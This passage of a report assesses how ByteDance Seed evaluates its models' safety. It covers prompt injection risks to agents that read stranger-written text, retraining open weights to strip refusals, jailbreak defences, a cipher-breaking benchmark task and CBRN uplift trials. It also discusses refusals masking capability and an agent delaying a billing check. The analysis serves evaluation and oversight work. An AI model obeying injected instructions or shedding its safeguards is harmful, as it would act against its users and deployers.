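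Seed also tested how well the model teaches school subjects, and Seed2.0 Pro scored higher than the four rival models. The test covers solving problems, writing questions, marking and explaining. It doesn't cover how the model responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm. This omission matters because education is one of the most common business uses of Seed's models.

The jailbreak research that Seed published in 2025 tested two defences, Answer-Then-Check and Any-Depth Alignment, on open models from other developers, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The experiments show that the defences can work, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed against Doubao.

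### Open models and newer releases

Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, needs a different kind of test. According to NVIDIA's *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct* (2025), Seed released it on Hugging Face on 20 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. NVIDIA also hosts the model and describes it as ready for commercial use, but notes that another company developed it.

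Further training can remove an open model's refusals, and Seed can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A test of Seed-OSS should therefore include versions that the testers have retrained to comply with harmful requests. If such a version still couldn't give useful help with a weapon, the release would be fairly safe in that respect, whatever the original model refused. Outsiders can run this test because the parameters are public.

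ByteDance Seed marketed Seed2.1 partly on reliability. Its *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) describes growing demand from users for reliable answers and consistent results. Its product page, *Seed2.1*, advertises reliable work on multi-step tasks from two versions, Pro and Turbo. This kind of reliability helps safety, since an agent that confuses two folders can do damage. But an agent can also reliably carry out an attacker's instructions, so a buyer needs separate evidence of how it handles such instructions.

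### Agent tests without an attacker

The agent scores in the two recent cards are good. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 61.9 on OSWorld, where the model operates a desktop computer, and 70.7 on AndroidWorld, where it operates a phone. Seed2.0 Pro scored 90.4 and 94.2 on two parts of $\tau^2$-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and a telephone company.

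These simulations include no attempts to trick the agent, such as the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which ByteDance tested AgentArmor. Seed's usage data suggests that such attacks are a real risk for its customers. Among business customers in mainland China who agreed to share their data, the most common use was processing unstructured information, such as user feedback or collections of documents. Strangers write much of that text and could put instructions in it. The success rate of such attacks is probably the most useful figure Seed could add to its next card.

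The card does contain some evidence about mistakes the model makes without being attacked. On WorldTravel, a benchmark in which the model plans a trip within limits on time, money and other things, Seed2.0 Pro scored 23.3%, second among nine models, behind GPT-5.2 at 32.7%. It failed much more often when a task had more than 15 connected requirements. In a comparison of the leading models, about a quarter of the failures involved wrong prices.

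A spending limit or a rule against contacting certain people is also a requirement. An agent that loses track of a budget as a plan grows more complicated may also lose track of its permissions, though the benchmark doesn't test that directly. The shopping agent in the AgentArmor demonstration failed in a similar way when it chose a product that cost more than its budget.

In another example, Seed2.0 is drawing a part in FreeCAD, a design program, and clicks the wrong tool. An error message appears, and the model closes it and continues. ByteDance Seed reasonably presents this as evidence that the model can correct itself. A wrong click does almost no harm in a drawing program but might be impossible to undo in a payments system. Small error rates also add up over a long task. With a 1% chance of error per click, 50 independent clicks would include at least one wrong one about 39% of the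 time.

A safety evaluation would count an agent's wrong actions, separate the reversible ones from the irreversible ones, and record whether the agent asked before doing something serious. ByteDance Seed's model card for Seed1.8 mentions that the model can recognize when it needs a user's help with a task on a phone. This is close to asking before a serious action, but the card's evaluation section gives no figure for it.

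Seed has already built a system that could help with such an evaluation. Language models read other models' test results, including their reasoning and records of their actions, and write a report on what went wrong. The analysis took 52 minutes for 278 customer-service cases and nine models. It found, for instance, that in some low-scoring cases Seed2.0 Pro put off checking a customer's bill for more than 30 turns.

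Seed could use the same system to look for actions that nobody authorised. The customer-service analysis used 1.8 million input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens, which would cost about a dollar at Seed2.0 Pro's listed prices. A model may miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself, so people would still have to check a sample.

### Breaking a simplified cipher

The Seed2.0 card's only example of anything like a cyberattack is an exercise from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The model received the code for a simplified version of FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s, and 32 messages in both plain and encrypted form. It had to work out the key and decrypt 100 other messages.

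The key has 80 bits, so there are $2^{80}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, possibilities. A program that tried a million keys a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all. Seed2.0 used a method called meet-in-the-middle:

1. It calculated forwards from the plain messages for every possible value of one 20-bit part of the key, and stored the results.
2. It calculated backwards from the encrypted messages for every value of another 20-bit part.
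3. It looked for places where the two calculations agreed, which left few combinations to check.

The two searches cover about 2.1 million values ($2 \times 2^{20}$), which takes seconds at the same speed. The model finished the whole task in 12 rounds of interaction and confirmed the key against all 32 pairs.

Seed points out that the method differs from the benchmark's own solution, and takes this as evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer. That is possible, but the model may instead have learned from one of the many attacks on FEAL that cryptographers have published since the 1980s. The result is impressive as programming but has little value as a safety test, because it is a single success that Seed selected, against a cipher already known to be insecure.

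A proper test of cyberattack ability would measure how often a model finds and exploits weaknesses in realistic software, and how far it gets through a protected network without help. It would also check whether the model refuses when the user isn't authorized to access the system. Seed2.0 is good at reading and repairing unfamiliar code, which makes this testing more important because attackers need many of the same skills.

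### Scientific ability and weapons risk

The parts of the three documents covered by the table contain no test of CBRN knowledge. The documents do show that Seed's models became much better at science and software between Seed1.5-Thinking in April 2025 and Seed2.0 in February 2026.

| Test | Seed1.5-Thinking | Seed1.8 | Seed2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 77.3 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
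| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 47.0 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | – | 45.2 | 55.8 |
| Seed's biology benchmark | – | 42.3 | 50.0 or 53.5 |

On the science questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 22.7% to 11.1%. The last row has two figures for Seed2.0 Pro because the card appears to list one benchmark under two names. The rival models' scores are the same in both entries, but Seed's differ.

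In the most relevant example in the Seed2.0 card, the model was asked how to study a particular part of mouse brain cells. It planned the genetic changes to the mice, the breeding, the extraction of the material and the measurements, with controls for contamination. Seed judged the answer as "exceeding typical PhD student expectations", but noted that the model's choice of marker protein might cause problems. In a second example, the model designed a computer simulation of how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, binds to a receptor. The plan was sensible, but the model made up details about protein structures and published papers.

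Neither task involves weapons. They matter because planning an experiment is a general skill that someone trying to grow a pathogen would also need. Invented details might ruin such a person's attempt, but they aren't a reliable safeguard, because an attacker can check them and Seed is working to remove this kind of error.

Good science scores fall far short of showing that a model could help someone cause mass casualties. That person would also have to obtain materials, work safely enough to survive, produce enough of the agent and find a way to spread it. Much of this depends on practical experience that exam questions don't test.

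### How developers measure help with a weapon

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by American AI companies, describes a more direct test called a threat simulation. Beginners attempt a harmless imitation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the difference in success:

$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

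Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 35 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With 20 people in each group, the same percentages would mean four successes without the model and seven with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Good trials therefore need many participants, which makes them slow and expensive, so developers usually start with written questions and simulated tasks.

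The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of such testing. One developer tested its model on mistakes made in real laboratories, as well as on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, and an outside organisation did some of the testing. Another developer covered all four parts of CBRN and set an alert threshold, meant to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous. Its model had not reached that threshold.

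A model's refusals can make it look less capable than it is. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had this problem with an unreleased model. One test measured how well the model could use specialised AI tools to design proteins that could have both useful and harmful applications. The model performed about as well as the leading models after SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so often that further analysis was difficult.

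The simplest correction is to count only the tasks that the model attempts. If it refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes 30 of the other 40, it scores 30% on all the tasks but 75% on those it attempted. The second figure is a better guide to what an attacker could get after a successful jailbreak, though it may be too high if the refused tasks were harder than the rest. A developer can avoid the problem by testing an internal version trained not to refuse, and separately measuring how well the public version's refusals resist jailbreaks.

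Seed could reasonably start with the WMDP questions, which researchers use to test unlearning. They take little time to run and would show whether the rise in general science scores extends to knowledge useful for weapons. A high score would justify the more expensive tests but would not prove that the models are dangerous.

### Seed's models of molecules and proteins

Seed also builds specialised scientific models, and their subject can make them sound more alarming than they are. In May 2026, the ByteDance Seed page on Hugging Face listed several:

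- ByteFF2 is a force field, which calculates the forces between atoms.
- CryoFM works with cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen molecules.
- ConfRover models the shapes that a protein can take.

The page also listed two related datasets, THEMol (20.1 million entries) and SCFbench. Separately, ByteDance has released Protenix, an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

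A simple force field adds up many small contributions to a molecule's energy:

$$E = \sum_{\text{bonds}} k\,(r - r_0)^2 + \sum_{i<j} \frac{C\,q_i q_j}{r_{ij}} + \dots$$

In the first sum, $r$ is the length of a bond, $r_0$ its natural length and $k$ its stiffness. The second sum covers the attraction and repulsion between atoms with charges $q_i$ and $q_j$ at a distance $r_{ij}$, and $C$ is a constant. For example, if $k$ is 300 kilocalories per mole per square ångström, stretching a bond by 0.1 ångström adds 3 kilocalories per mole. Chemists use such calculations to predict how a liquid flows or how a drug fits into a protein.

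The equation contains no information about whether a substance is poisonous, how to make it or where to buy the ingredients. A structure model has similar limits. It can predict a toxin's shape, but many of these shapes are already in public databases, and knowing one doesn't enable anyone to produce the toxin. The existence of these models is therefore not evidence of weapons risk, and a sensible CBRN policy would not restrict every tool that works with molecules.

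The risk would be higher for a model that designs new proteins or searches for toxic compounds, especially if a beginner could use it through a general assistant. SecureBio's protein-design test covers this combination. Seed2.0 already shows some of the necessary skill with scientific software. In one example in its model card, it found and fixed an error in PySCF, a quantum chemistry program, that had made a calculated energy wrong by a large amount. In the cannabidiol example, it chose the settings for a simulation program and explained how to analyse the output.

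Seed would learn more by testing its main model with such tools than by testing each tool alone. Specialised software is often hard to use, which keeps many people from misusing it, but an agent that can install and run it removes much of that difficulty.

### Outside measurements

ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reports that on 16 February 2026 Seed ranked sixth for text and third for images on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking is independent, but it measures preference rather than safety. Users may well vote against a model for refusing a request, even when the refusal was right.

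Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a more relevant project, a risk-monitoring platform described in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI says it runs the project because developers' own assessments are not standardised or independently checked.

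Seed's model cards contain discrepancies that checking can catch. The text of the Seed1.8 card gives a score of 93.2 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but the table gives 87.4. The Seed2.0 card says Seed2.0 Pro leads on HealthBench, a test of health advice, but its table puts GPT-5.2 ahead by 63.3 to 57.7. These look like editing mistakes and have little practical importance, but a similar mistake about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold would be serious.

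Concordia launched the second version of its platform on 19 July 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the platform's measures of risk had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. In September, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Seed's internal email about CBRN came a month later. Given the timing, official concern plausibly influenced the plan, though ByteDance has not given that as a reason.

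Outsiders can test the public version of Seed2.0 by buying access from ByteDance through Volcano Engine. They would need the company's help to test a model before release or a version without refusals.

### Public commitments and unpublished tests

In August 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covered 12 companies that had published frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The other companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but neither ByteDance nor any other Chinese company. The comparison came more than a year before Seed announced its department, and it covered published policies, not everything that companies do internally.

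A capability threshold commits a developer to act when a model's test results reach a set level. Without one, a developer can find that each new model is better at biology than the last, call each increase moderate, and release every model. METR reviewed 12 policies and found that most set such thresholds and nine address how often to run the tests.

Seed very probably has safety results that it hasn't published. It advertised for someone to design safety evaluations in its Global Data Team, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to test what its assistant tells them. It also has good reason to withhold some details, since a list of the biology questions that a model answers well could help an attacker choose what to ask. But Seed could publish summary results, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed or whether a model is below a defined CBRN threshold, without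 helping an attacker much.
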